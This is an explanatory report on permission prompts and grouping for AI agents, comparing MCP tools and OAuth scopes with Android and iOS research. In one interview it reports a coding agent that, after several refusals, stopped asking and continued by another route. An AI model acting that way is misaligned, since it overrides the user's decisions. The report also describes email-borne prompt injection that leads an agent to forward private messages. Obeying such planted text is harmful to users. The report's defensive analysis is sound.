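Even a perfectly worded warning carries little information if nearly every app has one. Felt and colleagues report that about 90% of apps have a permission warning. A later, narrower count found that 69% of the apps in Google's store requested at least one "dangerous" permission in the first half of 2021 (Boiwka, 2021, *2.34 million Google Play Store apps requested at least one dangerous permission*). Android uses that term for permissions that guard private data and need the user's explicit consent (Akanji, 2026).

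Bayes' rule shows how little a reader can learn from such a warning. Write *H* for "the app is harmful" and *W* for "the app has a warning". Then

P(*H* | *W*) = P(*W* | *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ P(*W*)

Since P(*W* | *H*), the share of harmful apps that have a warning, cannot exceed 1, seeing a warning can multiply the probability that an app is harmful by at most 1 ÷ P(*W*), where P(*W*) is the share of all apps that have one. If 69% of apps have a warning, that limit is 1.45, so if 1% of all apps are harmful, at most about 1.5% of the apps with warnings are. If 90% of apps have a warning, the limit is 1.11, and a reader loses almost nothing by ignoring it.

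One woman in the coffee shop used to worry when apps requested her location, but so many of her apps did so that she gradually stopped caring.

The argument applies only to the fact that a warning exists. A specific request can still be informative, especially if it is unusual for that kind of app. Google used this principle in its warnings to developers. A request that fewer than 3% of similar apps make could raise the probability of a problem more than thirtyfold.

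Agents could easily recreate the problem. Many MCP servers omit the hints about what their tools do, and a host should then assume that those tools could do harm. A host that warned about every such tool would show the same warning for one that searches a calendar and one that deletes every event in it.

### Sharing data with an assistant

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 203 Americans train an imaginary assistant in an online experiment. Each participant answered 20 questions about which data the assistant could share with tools such as a travel booker or a tax program. For each piece of data, they could choose to always share it, share it this time, withhold it this time or never share it. Five of the questions included data that the task did not need.

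The experiment opened with questions about privacy to make participants cautious, and every decision came with a warning that the assistant or its tools might collect unnecessary data. Yet no participant made the appropriate choice for every item, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of items. Participants shared too much much more often than they shared too little.

Participants also picked out the data they thought each task required, so Wu and colleagues could separate a mistaken belief about the task from a careless grant. Adding together the two options for sharing gives these rates:

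| Did the task need the data? | Did the participant think so? | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

People who wrongly thought the task needed the data shared it 78% of the time, so a tool that can make a request look relevant will usually get the data. More surprisingly, the last row shows that participants who correctly recognised that the data was unnecessary still shared it in more than a third of cases.

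They seem to have judged data more by how sensitive it sounded than by whether the task required it. They overshared the name of a Slack workspace in 88.9% of cases, perhaps because it seemed harmless. They withheld passport details 54% of the time and a child's name 65.1% of the time, though such details are often essential to the task. Refusing to share a child's name is a reasonable choice even if the booking then fails, but it counts as an error in the experiment.

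Participants weren't risking their real passports, so they may have shared more freely than they would at home. But the study warned them about unnecessary data at every step, which few real assistants would do. When requests included unnecessary data, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6%. Wu and colleagues then used the answers to train a model that predicts a user's later decisions.

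### What programmers believe about their agents

Professional programmers should find this easier. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed another 115.

In the survey, 73% of respondents believed that they fully understood how their agents behave, but 62.6% doubted that agents were really taking the actions they claimed to take. At least a third must therefore have held both views. These views are compatible, since someone may understand an agent well enough to distrust its reports, but the interviews suggest that people understand their agents less well than the survey answers imply. Almost half of the interviewees admitted to partial understanding or none, and several could follow only what the agent displayed. One of them said, "I only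 understand the output of what it's giving me."

Salerno and colleagues did not quiz anyone, so nobody knows how these programmers would score on a test like Felt's. Their reports of how they read prompts don't suggest thorough study:

- 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, and 33.6% skimmed them.
- 31.8% checked which file the request named, and 25.2% concentrated on the command or the title.
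- 20.6% approved by default, and 33.6% had become less careful over time.

They relied on a few rules of thumb instead of a full assessment. 98.1% were more willing to grant access that was read-only, and 81.3% were more willing if the request had clear bounds. About two thirds were less likely to approve a deletion, or a request that did not fit the task. Many also had fixed limits. 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% would never let it see email or other personal information, which would rule out the assistant with access to Gmail.

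These rules are sensible, and applying the one about fitting the task requires the judgement that Android users found hardest. But the rules can mislead users, for example by making read-only access seem safe. The attack that Parkinson and colleagues described began with reading private repositories.

Understanding the request correctly did not always help either. One interviewee approved an action expecting one result, and the agent did something else. The same person said that after they refused several requests while debugging, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. They could not tell whether this other way respected their refusals. Another interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed.

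### Tool names, arguments and changing purposes

Google wrote Android's permission labels for users, and users still misread them. Developers write MCP tool names and descriptions mainly for the model. A good description for the model explains when to call the tool and how to fill in the arguments, but it does not need to mention what could go wrong. Each server's author also chooses their own names, so users cannot learn a single vocabulary, as they could in principle with Android's 134 permissions.

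The Android findings give reason to doubt that people will understand tool names, but they don't prove that tool names are harder to understand than Android permissions. `delete_file` is plainer than "read phone state and identity", and a host could have a language model rewrite the definitions for its users, though a misleading description would probably produce a misleading summary. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Salerno and colleagues tested how well people understand tool names.

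Arguments make a bigger difference, because the effect of `send_email` or a shell tool varies with each call. Felt and colleagues could mark their quiz because each Android permission had a fixed scope, but a user who approves an agent's tool in advance has to imagine every call the agent might make. A prompt at the moment of use can show the arguments, and "delete Contracts/draft-2.pdf" is far easier to understand than "modify/delete SD card contents". An agent's host could therefore do better than Android did if the arguments are short and the user recognises them, but not if the argument is a forty-line script.

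An agent's purpose is also harder to define. A user needs no technical knowledge to see that a torch app doesn't need their contacts, but nobody can judge a general assistant's requests by what kind of software it is. The user can instead compare the requests with the task they have just typed, but they may not know which steps that task takes. If the assistant asks to delete a file while saving Dana's contract, it may be removing an old draft to avoid a duplicate, or it may be following an instruction in someone's email.

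People are good at finding innocent explanations for permission requests. Participants in a study by Kelley, Cranor and Sadeh made up reasons when asked why an app might need a certain permission. An agent's user may not have to make up a reason, since the model can generate a plausible one on request.

The expert minority could protect other users less with AI assistants than on Android. Everyone who installed a given version of an Android app saw the same permission list, so one careful reader could warn the rest in a review. Experts can also review an MCP server and its tools, but they cannot review an email before the assistant drafts it, because its recipient and attachments depend on the user's request and on what the assistant has read by then.

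## Grouping many tools into few permissions

A permission group is a set of permissions that the user sees and grants as one. Grouping makes a long list short enough to read, but each approval then allows more.

How much more access the assistant gets than it needs depends on how the designer groups the tools. Suppose the assistant has only seven tools: `search_mail`, `send_mail` and `delete_mail` for Gmail, `read_file`, `upload_file` and `delete_file` for Dropbox, and `post_message` for Slack. To file Dana's contract and tell the team, it needs `search_mail`, `upload_file` and `post_message`. The table shows what the assistant gets if the user approves every entry that the task needs.

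| How the list is arranged | Entries on the list | Entries the task needs | Tools the agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per tool | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| By service: Gmail, Dropbox, Slack | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| By access: read, change | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| By consequence: read private data, save files, send, delete | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Grouping by service or by access produces the shortest permission lists but gives the agent every tool, including the two that delete things. Grouping by consequence makes the list slightly longer and keeps deletion separate. Real tool catalogues are harder to divide because many tools do several things at once.

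### Android's groups

Android groups permissions by the kind of data or hardware they involve. Until June 2014, its installation screen listed an app's "dangerous" permissions individually, and a "see all" button revealed the rest. Google then sorted the permissions into 13 groups and showed only the group names. Tapping a name brought up a general description, which did not list the permissions the app had requested. In *Usability versus Privacy instead of Usable Privacy*, Gerber, Volkamer and Renaud report that Google wanted the new screens to make informed decisions easier, but argue that they made them harder.

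A group's name could make a request look bigger than it was. A QR-code scanner that needed only the camera appeared to request access to the camera or microphone, because the two shared a group. Grouping could also make a request look smaller, since an app with four permissions from one group seemed to request less than an app with one permission from each of two groups. A user who preferred apps with fewer permissions might therefore choose the one with more.

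Users could not easily guess what a group contained either. Permission to read browser bookmarks was in "Device and app history", but permission to change them was in "Other". The installation screen did not show "Other". To see it, users had to scroll to the bottom of the app's page and follow a link.

Android used to hold back an update that requested a new dangerous permission until the user approved it. SecurityWeek quotes Google's explanation that, under the new system, an app with access to a group "may use any of the individual permissions that are part of that group". An app that could read the phone's storage could therefore gain permission to change it through an automatic update, without the user hearing about it.

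Gerber and colleagues did not test the screens on users, so their work doesn't show how many people the groups misled. The change probably mattered most to the few people who had read the old list and to anyone who relied on those readers' reviews.

### Permissions gained without a prompt

Android 6 replaced the installation screen with runtime prompts in 2015 but kept the groups. It had 24 dangerous permissions in nine groups, and the camera and the microphone now had a group each. Other groups were still broad. The phone group, for example, covered reading the phone's state, placing calls, and reading or changing the call history. Many apps read the phone's state for routine reasons, such as closing a keyboard when a call comes in. Once the user had allowed that, an app update could add permission to read the call history, and Android would grant it without showing a dialog.

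*Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with an open-source app that reminds people of birthdays. The app needs the contact list. The researchers made an update that also requested access to the list of accounts on the phone and sent that list to their own server. Android granted the new permission automatically because it was in the same group as the contacts permission.

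They then measured how often real apps gained permissions this way. They collected 2,865,553 releases of Android apps and compared each release's manifest with the previous one. If a release requested a new permission from a group the app already used, they counted the permission as automatically granted, assuming the user had approved the earlier request. They found such grants in about 17% of the apps from ApkPure, an independent app store, and about 7% of those from AndroZoo, a research archive.

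Those percentages overstate the danger, because many of the grants gave the app nothing new. In 39,737 of the 55,442 AndroZoo apps that Calciati and colleagues flagged, the app gained permission to read storage it could already write to, and write permission includes read permission. They left these cases out of their detailed breakdown but evidently kept them in the totals. The grants in the breakdown add up to roughly 24,000 for AndroZoo and 1,550 for ApkPure, so at most about 3% of AndroZoo apps and 12% of ApkPure apps can have gained a new ability.

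Calciati and colleagues found that apps contained code that used at least 56% of the permissions they were granted automatically, and about three quarters of those for precise location and for reading text messages. They also ran 400 releases by hand and inspected the most suspicious ones. A version of Good Habit, a children's quiz, published on 9 August 2016 requested access to the list of accounts. A new version two days later also requested the contact list, and it sent every contact to a remote server as soon as it started. A keyboard app with over 100 million installations gained access to the call history through the phone group and contained code to send it to a server, although that code was hard to trigger.

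Google later narrowed some groups. Android 9 moved the call history into its own group, so an app with access to the phone's state could no longer gain access to the call history without asking the user. Calciati and colleagues suggested alerting the user when an updated app first uses a permission it gained automatically.

Android could have fixed this without abandoning groups. It could have shown the user one entry for contacts, granted only the permissions the app had requested so far, and asked again when an update added another. An agent's host can do the same. If a user approves a group of Dropbox tools and the server later adds `delete_file`, the host can treat the new tool as unapproved. The user sees an extra prompt only when the group changes.

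### Over-privilege built into the group

Groups can also give an app too much access as soon as the user installs it. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) studied SmartThings, Samsung's system for controlling locks, alarms and other household devices. SmartThings apps request "capabilities", which each bundle several commands and readings. The lock capability, for instance, includes both locking and unlocking.

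One app in the SmartThings store locked the door automatically. It only used the lock command, but its permission also let it unlock the door. An attacker who took over the app could lock the family out or let a burglar in. Many devices have pairs of commands like this, where one is much more dangerous than the other. For example, turning an oven on can start a fire, while turning it off is fairly safe.

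Fernandes and colleagues analysed the source code of 499 apps and found that over 55% did not use everything in the capabilities they had requested. This figure is not comparable with the third of Android apps that Felt and colleagues found to be over-privileged. Felt and colleagues' tool would have passed the auto-lock app, because the app uses the lock capability. Fernandes and colleagues looked for unused parts within each capability, where most of the excess was.

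SmartThings also had a second, coarser layer of grouping. During installation, the user chose which compatible devices the app could use. The app received every capability of each chosen device, including those it had not requested. An app that wanted to check the battery of a door lock could also open the lock and set new entry codes. Fernandes and colleagues found that 42% of apps had received capabilities that they neither requested nor used. Another 68 apps provided extra features by using capabilities they had never requested.

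To show the risk, the researchers built an app that claimed to be a battery monitor and requested only the battery capability. When the user programmed a new door code, the app captured it and sent it out by text message. A user could not have spotted this at installation, because the screen showed the lock's name but did not mention codes.

Felt and colleagues had traced much of Android apps' excess permissions to developers' mistakes, but here even a careful developer could not request less. An agent's host would create the same problem if it offered a single approval for every tool on the Dropbox server. A user who wanted the assistant to read one file would have to let it delete files too.

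### Grouping by OAuth scope

Services such as Gmail already group their operations into OAuth scopes. MiniScope, the system that Zhu and colleagues used to audit the connectors of ChatGPT and Claude, builds on these existing groups. It sits between the agent and the services, and it works as follows:

1. It reads each service's public documentation to learn which scopes allow which operations.
2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If everything that scope A allows is also allowed by scope B, then A goes below B.
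3. When the user makes a request, the agent submits a plan that lists the operations it intends to call.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan, and MiniScope asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't already have.
5. MiniScope checks every call against the approved scopes. It holds the user's real credentials and adds them only to calls that pass, so the agent cannot go around it.

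The solver's task is an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem in which each choice is a whole number. Let *E* be the set of operations in the plan and *O*(*v*) the set of operations that scope *v* allows. Let *x*(*v*) be 1 if the solver selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. In a slightly simplified notation, the solver must

minimise Σ cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*), summed over all scopes *v*,

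so that for every operation *e* in *E*, Σ *x*(*v*) ≥ 1, summed over the scopes *v* whose *O*(*v*) contains *e*.

The second line means that at least one selected scope must allow each operation in the plan. Zhu and colleagues set the cost of a scope to the number of operations it allows. For example, suppose a mail service has these three scopes:

| Scope | Operations it allows | Cost |
|---|---|---|
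| read | list, get | 2 |
| send | send | 1 |
| full | list, get, send, delete | 4 |

If the plan consists of get and send, the two conditions are

*x*(read) + *x*(full) ≥ 1, for get

*x*(send) + *x*(full) ≥ 1, for send

Both are satisfied by "full", with a weight of 4, or by "read" and "send" together, with a total weight of 3. The solver picks the lower total, so it selects "read" and "send", and the agent cannot delete anything. The agent does gain the list operation, which the plan doesn't need, because the service offers no scope for get alone.

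Suppose the agent reads an email containing an instruction to delete the message after replying. If the agent follows it and adds delete to its plan, MiniScope has to ask the user for "full", and the user has a chance to notice. But if the instruction is to forward private messages to a stranger, the agent needs only get and send, which the user has already approved, so MiniScope allows the calls. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not protect against misuse within an approved scope.

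### How much scopes shorten the list

The ten services that Zhu and colleagues studied vary widely in how they group their operations. Gmail has 79 operations and 10 scopes, and Dropbox has 120 operations and 13 scopes, but Slack has roughly 250 operations and 84 scopes. An assistant connected to all three would have about 450 operations under about 110 scopes, nearly as many as the 134 permissions that Android users could not tell apart. But MiniScope's users never have to read the full list, because the solver shows them only the scopes that a plan requires.

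To estimate how often users would see a confirmation prompt, Zhu and colleagues had a language model write three months of plausible Gmail requests. They simulated several kinds of user. One always chose "Always allow", one always chose "Allow once", one permanently allowed only read-only scopes, and one was a language model told to care about security. MiniScope required confirmation for 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user. The language-model user faced about a quarter as many confirmations as it would have by approving each operation separately.

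This simulation involved no people and counted confirmations without checking whether the decisions were good. Users see fewer prompts because permanently approving a scope lets the agent use every operation in it, including operations that the original request did not involve.

### Names that don't match their contents

A prompt for a scope includes the service's own short description of it, and the scope's name can be misleading. Zhu and colleagues found that Outlook's `Mail.ReadWrite` does not include everything in `Mail.Read`, although its name sounds as if it does. In Google Calendar, `events.public.readonly` allows more operations than `events.readonly`, even though it sounds narrower.

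In the Google case, a scope's name may be a better guide to privacy than its place in MiniScope's hierarchy. The hierarchy ranks scopes by the operations they allow, not by the events those operations can reach. It therefore ranks a scope that covers only public events above one whose name has no such limit, because the public-events scope allows more operations. A user who wants to keep private appointments private would probably reverse that order.

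### Plans with no single smallest grant

Counting operations also treats deleting an email as no worse than listing the inbox. Suppose the mail service in the example adds a scope called "purge", which allows get and delete. For a plan that consists only of get, "read" and "purge" both have a cost of 2, so the solver could pick either, even though only "read" is harmless. Neither scope contains the other, so the hierarchy doesn't help either. Zhu and colleagues let developers define their own cost, and giving delete a cost of 5 would settle this case, but someone would have to decide how bad each operation is.

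*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) examines how common such cases are in the official permission tables of Google's services and of Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach Microsoft 365 data. Xu calls a grant minimal if it suffices for the task and no other sufficient grant allows only part of what it allows. Like the plan with get, 3.2% of the Google tasks and around 30% of the Microsoft ones had several minimal grants. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so the rates for real requests may differ.

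The choice between minimal grants can matter a great deal. A program that needs to read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, can use either of these scopes:

| Scope | Operations it allows | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 |

A solver that counts operations would select `bigquery`, even though it can change more than twice as many things. Someone worried about leaks might accept that choice, but someone worried about damage would not. Xu compared minimal grants by four measures: the total number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services they reach, and whether they include administrative functions. For 28.7% of the Google pairs, at least two of the measures disagreed about which grant was smaller. For Microsoft, the figure was 23.4% when the program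 acts for a signed-in user and 15.7% when it acts on its own.

Microsoft's risk ratings often do not distinguish broad permissions from narrower alternatives. For example, two permissions let a program manage the records of which apps can access an organisation's data. One covers 355 operations and the other 11, but Microsoft gives both the highest of its four ratings. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. This would suit an administrator who sets up a connector once, but it would give a user who wants a contract filed even more to read.

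Xu's results also suggest that MiniScope's solver may be more elaborate than it needs to be. Zhu and colleagues rejected the simple method of choosing the narrowest scope for each operation separately, because the combined scopes may be larger than necessary. When Xu tried a similar step-by-step method on 23,448 made-up Google workflows, it produced a minimal grant for the whole workflow in about 99% of cases.

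### Language models choosing the scopes

A developer could skip the solver and ask a language model which scopes a plan needs. Zhu and colleagues tested this in 2025 by giving models the plan and the full table of scopes and operations. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the solver's answer in 70% to 83% of cases, while the open models Qwen3-30B and Llama-3.1-70B matched it in 20% to 34%.

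The better models usually requested enough permissions for the task, and their typical mistake was to request too many. In tasks involving three services, the permissions GPT-5 chose allowed 1.12 times as many operations on average as the solver's, and those chosen by the other two leading models allowed almost 1.5 times as many. Models did worst with services such as Google Calendar, whose scopes overlap in several layers, and best with services where each operation belongs to one scope.

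Newer models seem to be better at this. In October 2026, Xu reported that six frontier models chose a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions about Microsoft tasks. However, the models picked from a short list of grants that would all have worked, which is easier than putting one together from a full table. And in 22.1% of the decisions, another grant on the list was at least as small as the chosen one by all four measures and smaller by at least one. A solver is therefore still the safer choice for this step, and it adds only 1% to 6% to the agent's running time, according to Zhu and colleagues.

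### Grouping by consequence

Scopes and data types suit the people who build services. A user is more likely to care whether the assistant can spend money, send something in their name, delete something or read something private. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, proposes using these four consequences as the permissions. The user sets a rule for each consequence, and the rule covers every tool that has it, across all services. A rule against deleting, for example, would cover both `delete_mail` and `delete_file`.

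For this to work, someone has to determine the consequences of every tool. Yan built a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server and has a language model, Claude Sonnet 5, label each tool. The model uses the tool's name, description and argument format to label what the tool can do (such as read, modify, delete, send or spend), what kind of sensitive data it handles, and whether it affects other people, money or the physical world.

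Yan tested the labels for what tools can do on 120 tools, chosen from a collection of 538 to include many ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people labelled each tool independently and largely agreed. Yan compared their labels with those from four automatic methods. An exact match means a method gave a tool all the right labels and no wrong ones. The last column ignores missing or extra secondary labels.

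| Method | Exact match | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keywords such as "delete" in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| OAuth-style scopes | 16.7% | 75.8% |
| Copying the labels of the most similar tool | 43.3% | 45.8% |

OAuth-style scopes did very badly in Yan's test, which did not use the scopes of any real service. The method sorted each tool into one of three levels (read, write or administer) and gave it labels based on that level. Such broad levels can hardly produce an exact match, since sending an email and editing a file may both count as writing. Real services often draw finer distinctions, as Slack does with its 84 scopes. The test is therefore good evidence against grouping tools into read and write, but not much evidence about Gmail's or Slack's actual scopes.

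Yan had used 20 of the 120 tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model's labels matched exactly in 69.0% of cases. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels on different runs, while ten clear-cut tools each kept the same labels on every run.

To test the effect of these errors, Yan simulated a rule of "never" for each type of action. The rules failed to block 14% of the tools they should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user whenever the model was unsure reduced the missed tools to 11% but led to more unnecessary prompts. The improvement was small because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. None of the tools had deliberately misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on their own.

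Even perfect labels would leave the categories broad. In Yan's user study, "spend money" covered both an airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass they had not. A shell tool falls into nearly every category. Yan's program applies the strictest rule that matches, so a user who forbids deleting would also block the shell entirely.

### Which grouping hides least

Consequence categories hide the least from the person who approves the grant. They don't show which service the agent will use, who will receive a message or how much a purchase will cost, but they do show whether the agent can do something hard to undo. A permission labeled "Gmail" or "change" would not show that. SmartThings users who saw only the name of a lock had no way to learn that a battery monitor could open it.

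Scopes are the better unit for the software that enforces the grant, because each scope allows a defined set of operations and the service rejects all others. A rule based on consequences fails whenever a label is wrong.

A host could combine the two by enforcing scopes and describing their consequences to the user. Before asking for "full" in the mail example, it would tell the user that the assistant will be able to delete email. People could write and check these descriptions in advance, because Gmail, Slack and Dropbox together have only about 110 scopes and the same descriptions would serve every user. The host then wouldn't have to rely on a model to label each tool correctly. Nobody has yet tested whether users understand such descriptions better than the current ones. If a service puts reading and deleting in the same scope, the user would also still have to accept both.

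## Runtime prompts: asking at the moment of use

A host has to decide when to describe a permission, as well as how. A user who is told when first connecting Gmail that the assistant can delete email doesn't know when it might do so. If the host instead asks when the assistant is about to delete a message from Dana, the user can compare the request with what they asked the assistant to do. Phone makers relied on this difference when they adopted runtime prompts, and Claude Code originally used such prompts too.

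### From installation to first use

Apple expanded its runtime prompts after a scandal in early 2012, when users learned that apps, most notably the social network Path, were uploading entire address books without asking. Two members of Congress wrote to Apple about its policies, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires User Permission Before Apps Can Access Personal Data* (2012). At the time, iOS prompted users only about location and notifications. iOS 6, released later that year, added dialogs for contacts, calendars, reminders and photos. Apple's *iOS SDK Release Notes for iOS 6* explain that the dialog appears only the first time an app requests contacts or calendar data, and that later requests reuse the answer. Developers can add a short "purpose" string to tell users why the app wants the data.

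Google followed with Android 6 in 2015, for convenience as well as privacy. Lake (2015), in *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*, told developers that people could now start using an app without first accepting a list of permissions, and that an update needing a new permission would no longer have to wait for the user's approval. Developers could also choose when to ask, so that the user would see what the request was for. If the user refused, the app could explain why it needed the permission and ask again, but from the second dialog onwards the user could choose "Don't ask again".

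Browser extensions changed in a similar way. Many extensions used to request lasting access to every website. Since Chrome 70, users have been able to limit an extension to a list of sites or require a click before it can access the current page (Chromium Blog, 2018).

Chrome also offers developers a permission called `activeTab`, which involves no prompt. Chrome for Developers gives the example of an extension that saves clippings from web pages. With `activeTab`, the extension gets access to a page when the user clicks its button, and loses that access when the user moves to another site or closes the tab. An attacker who takes over the extension has to wait for a click and then gets only that tab. The click works as a grant because it also starts the job. A typed request to an assistant starts a job too, but "file Dana's contract" doesn't identify the operations involved as exactly as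 a click identifies a tab.

### Saving prompts for when nothing else works

Three years before Android's change, *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) argued that platforms should use runtime prompts sparingly. All apps compete for the same limited human attention, so a trivial prompt makes the next one less effective. Prompts also interrupt people who are trying to do something else. People read a question and consider what they know when they have a reason to think about it, but someone who wants to get back to their email looks for a quick cue and clicks.

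Felt and colleagues therefore ranked four ways to grant a permission by how little attention they demand, and proposed using the first one that fits. They applied the scheme to 83 smartphone permissions. The last column of the table shows how it applies to the assistant.

| Mechanism | When to use it | Share of permissions | For the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic grant | The user can easily undo the action, or abuse would only be annoying | 55% | Saving a draft email |
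| Trusted interface | The user starts the action or can alter it | 23% | Previewing an email before pressing "Send" |
| Runtime prompt | The methods above don't fit, and the user can answer | 16% | Deleting a file permanently |
| Warning at installation | The software must be able to act without immediate approval | 6% | Filing contracts overnight |

A trusted interface is a part of the screen that the platform controls, so the app cannot fake it. For example, a user who picks two albums in the phone's own photo chooser gives the app access to only those albums. The user has to choose photos anyway, so granting access takes no extra effort. In the twenty most popular free iPhone apps, the scheme would have produced an average of 0.25 runtime prompts per app. Felt and colleagues did not test whether users would read those few prompts more carefully.

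The scheme fits agents less well than phones. An agent picks most of its own steps, so fewer actions begin with a user's click that could also grant permission. Previews still work for emails and calendar entries, because the user can correct them before they go out. But an agent that works for hours while its user is away needs approval in advance, and Felt and colleagues ranked advance approval last.

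### What a single prompt misses

Prompting on first use assumes that later uses will resemble the first. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Android Permissions Remystified* by lending modified Android phones to 36 people for a week. The phones recorded each of the 27 million times an app used a permission.

Only a quarter of those uses occurred while the person was using the app or had some sign that it was running, such as music playing. Sixty percent occurred with the screen off. Android displays an icon when an app uses the GPS sensor, but the icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, because apps mostly got locations from phone masts, nearby Wi-Fi networks or stored readings.

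A phone cannot prompt every time an app obtains personal data. In the logs, apps obtained a person's location, text messages or browsing history 5,111 times a day on average, or about once every 17 seconds.

At the end of the week, participants looked at screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. They said they would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. For about half of the requests they wanted to block, they thought the app didn't need the access. One said, "I don't understand why this app would do anything with SMS." For about a third of them, they considered the data private. Because the refusals were hypothetical, participants didn't have to deal with an app that stopped working.

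Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that asking for permission only the first time was a mistake. Someone might let an app use their location while they look at a map, then be surprised that it still does so when the phone is in their pocket. "Always Allow" creates the same problem for an agent's tools.

*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017) proposed a compromise in which a model predicts whether the circumstances have changed enough to ask again. The most useful clues were which app was in the foreground and whether the requesting app was visible. Bonné, Peddinti and colleagues report in *Exploring decision making with Android's runtime permission dialogs using in-context surveys* (2017) that, in a study of 131 people, the model matched users' preferences far more accurately than a single prompt did.

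### What phone users refuse

Bonné and colleagues studied the real permission decisions of 157 Americans, who for six weeks used their own phones with an app that surveyed them just after they answered a prompt. They granted 84% of requests, and about half the participants refused at least once.

Their reasons suggest that the timing helped. In 68% of grants, people said they wanted a feature that needed the permission. The most common reason for refusing, given in 41% of refusals, was that the app shouldn't need the access. Only about one grant in ten was partly to dismiss the dialog. These users were judging whether the access suited the purpose, which users of the old installation screen rarely did.

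Many grants still didn't reflect what people wanted. In 10% of cases, participants who had just granted a permission said they minded the app having it. In a final survey, Bonné and colleagues asked participants about permissions they had granted, but described the data concretely, for example as photos instead of "storage". Participants were "not at all comfortable" with 29% of these. Some had probably not realised what the permission covered.

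Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*, repeated the exercise with 1,719 people in ten countries and regions and found almost the same refusal rate, 16.7%. People refused 26.9% of the requests they said they hadn't expected and 12.2% of those they had. Most of the permissions they predicted when installing an app were ones the app never requested, but by the time a prompt appeared, they had expected 72% of the requests.

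Cao and colleagues also report that explanations halved refusals, from 15.4% to 7.1%, but this result is doubtful. Some apps explain a request on a screen of their own, with buttons such as "Yes" and "Not now". If the user picks "Not now", the app may never bring up Android's dialog, so the count misses the refusal. Cao and colleagues identified 540 refusals of this kind by hand but left them out of their rates. The rate of 7.1% comes from about 1,804 explained requests, so it represents roughly 128 refusals. Adding the other 540 gives

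(128 + 540) ÷ (1,804 + 540) ≈ 28%

By this rough count, people refused explained requests more often than unexplained ones. The explanation screens may mostly have let people refuse before Android could record the refusal.

The study also shows that phones rarely prompt users for permission. Participants made 36,152 decisions in 30 days, or about 21 each, less than one a day.

### Habituation and its remedies

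People pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, an effect called habituation. Felt and colleagues note in their review of earlier research that habituation also spreads to other warnings that look similar. In their conference slides, they cite a 2010 study by Motiee in which 95% of participants consented to fake versions of the dialog that Windows shows before a program makes changes to the system. That figure alone doesn't prove that repetition was the cause, since some participants may never have understood the dialog.

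Phone makers have responded by making grants narrower or shorter. Android 10 let users grant an app access to their location only while they were using it, and Cao and colleagues found that two thirds of location grants on that version took this option. Participants said they would have preferred to make 24% of their grants temporary. Android 11 introduced one-time grants for location, the microphone and the camera.

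A temporary grant limits the damage from a careless answer, but the app has to ask again, and repeated prompts make users more habituated. `activeTab` avoids the extra prompts because the user renews the grant by using the extension. An agent's host has no equally convenient signal, so a user who always picks "Allow Once" may face a prompt at every step.

### Prompts in a coding agent

Anthropic describes developers using Claude Code as making dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, whereas the phone users Cao studied made 21 in a month. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with prompts switched off entirely.

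The users' 97% approval rate doesn't show that they had stopped reading. If 99% of commands are harmless, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them. To find out whether users notice the dangerous ones, a study has to plant some and record whether users approve them.

Anthropic ran a study with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew it only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic then ran its automated reviewer on the same commands.

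The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the reviewer blocked 89%. The published figures are enough to reconstruct how their decisions overlapped:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked only 5.2% of the commands that the reviewer missed, compared with 14.6% of those it caught. If each command had needed approval from both, the share blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

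The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as they went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same. This looks like habituation, although Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If it did so after a set amount of time, people who clicked quickly would have seen more prompts by then, so the group with 50 or more prompts would contain more careless testers. Choosing the prompt at random would rule this out.

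### How far to trust the result

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and doesn't list the commands, so nobody else can check whether those commands happened to be the kind its reviewer handles best.

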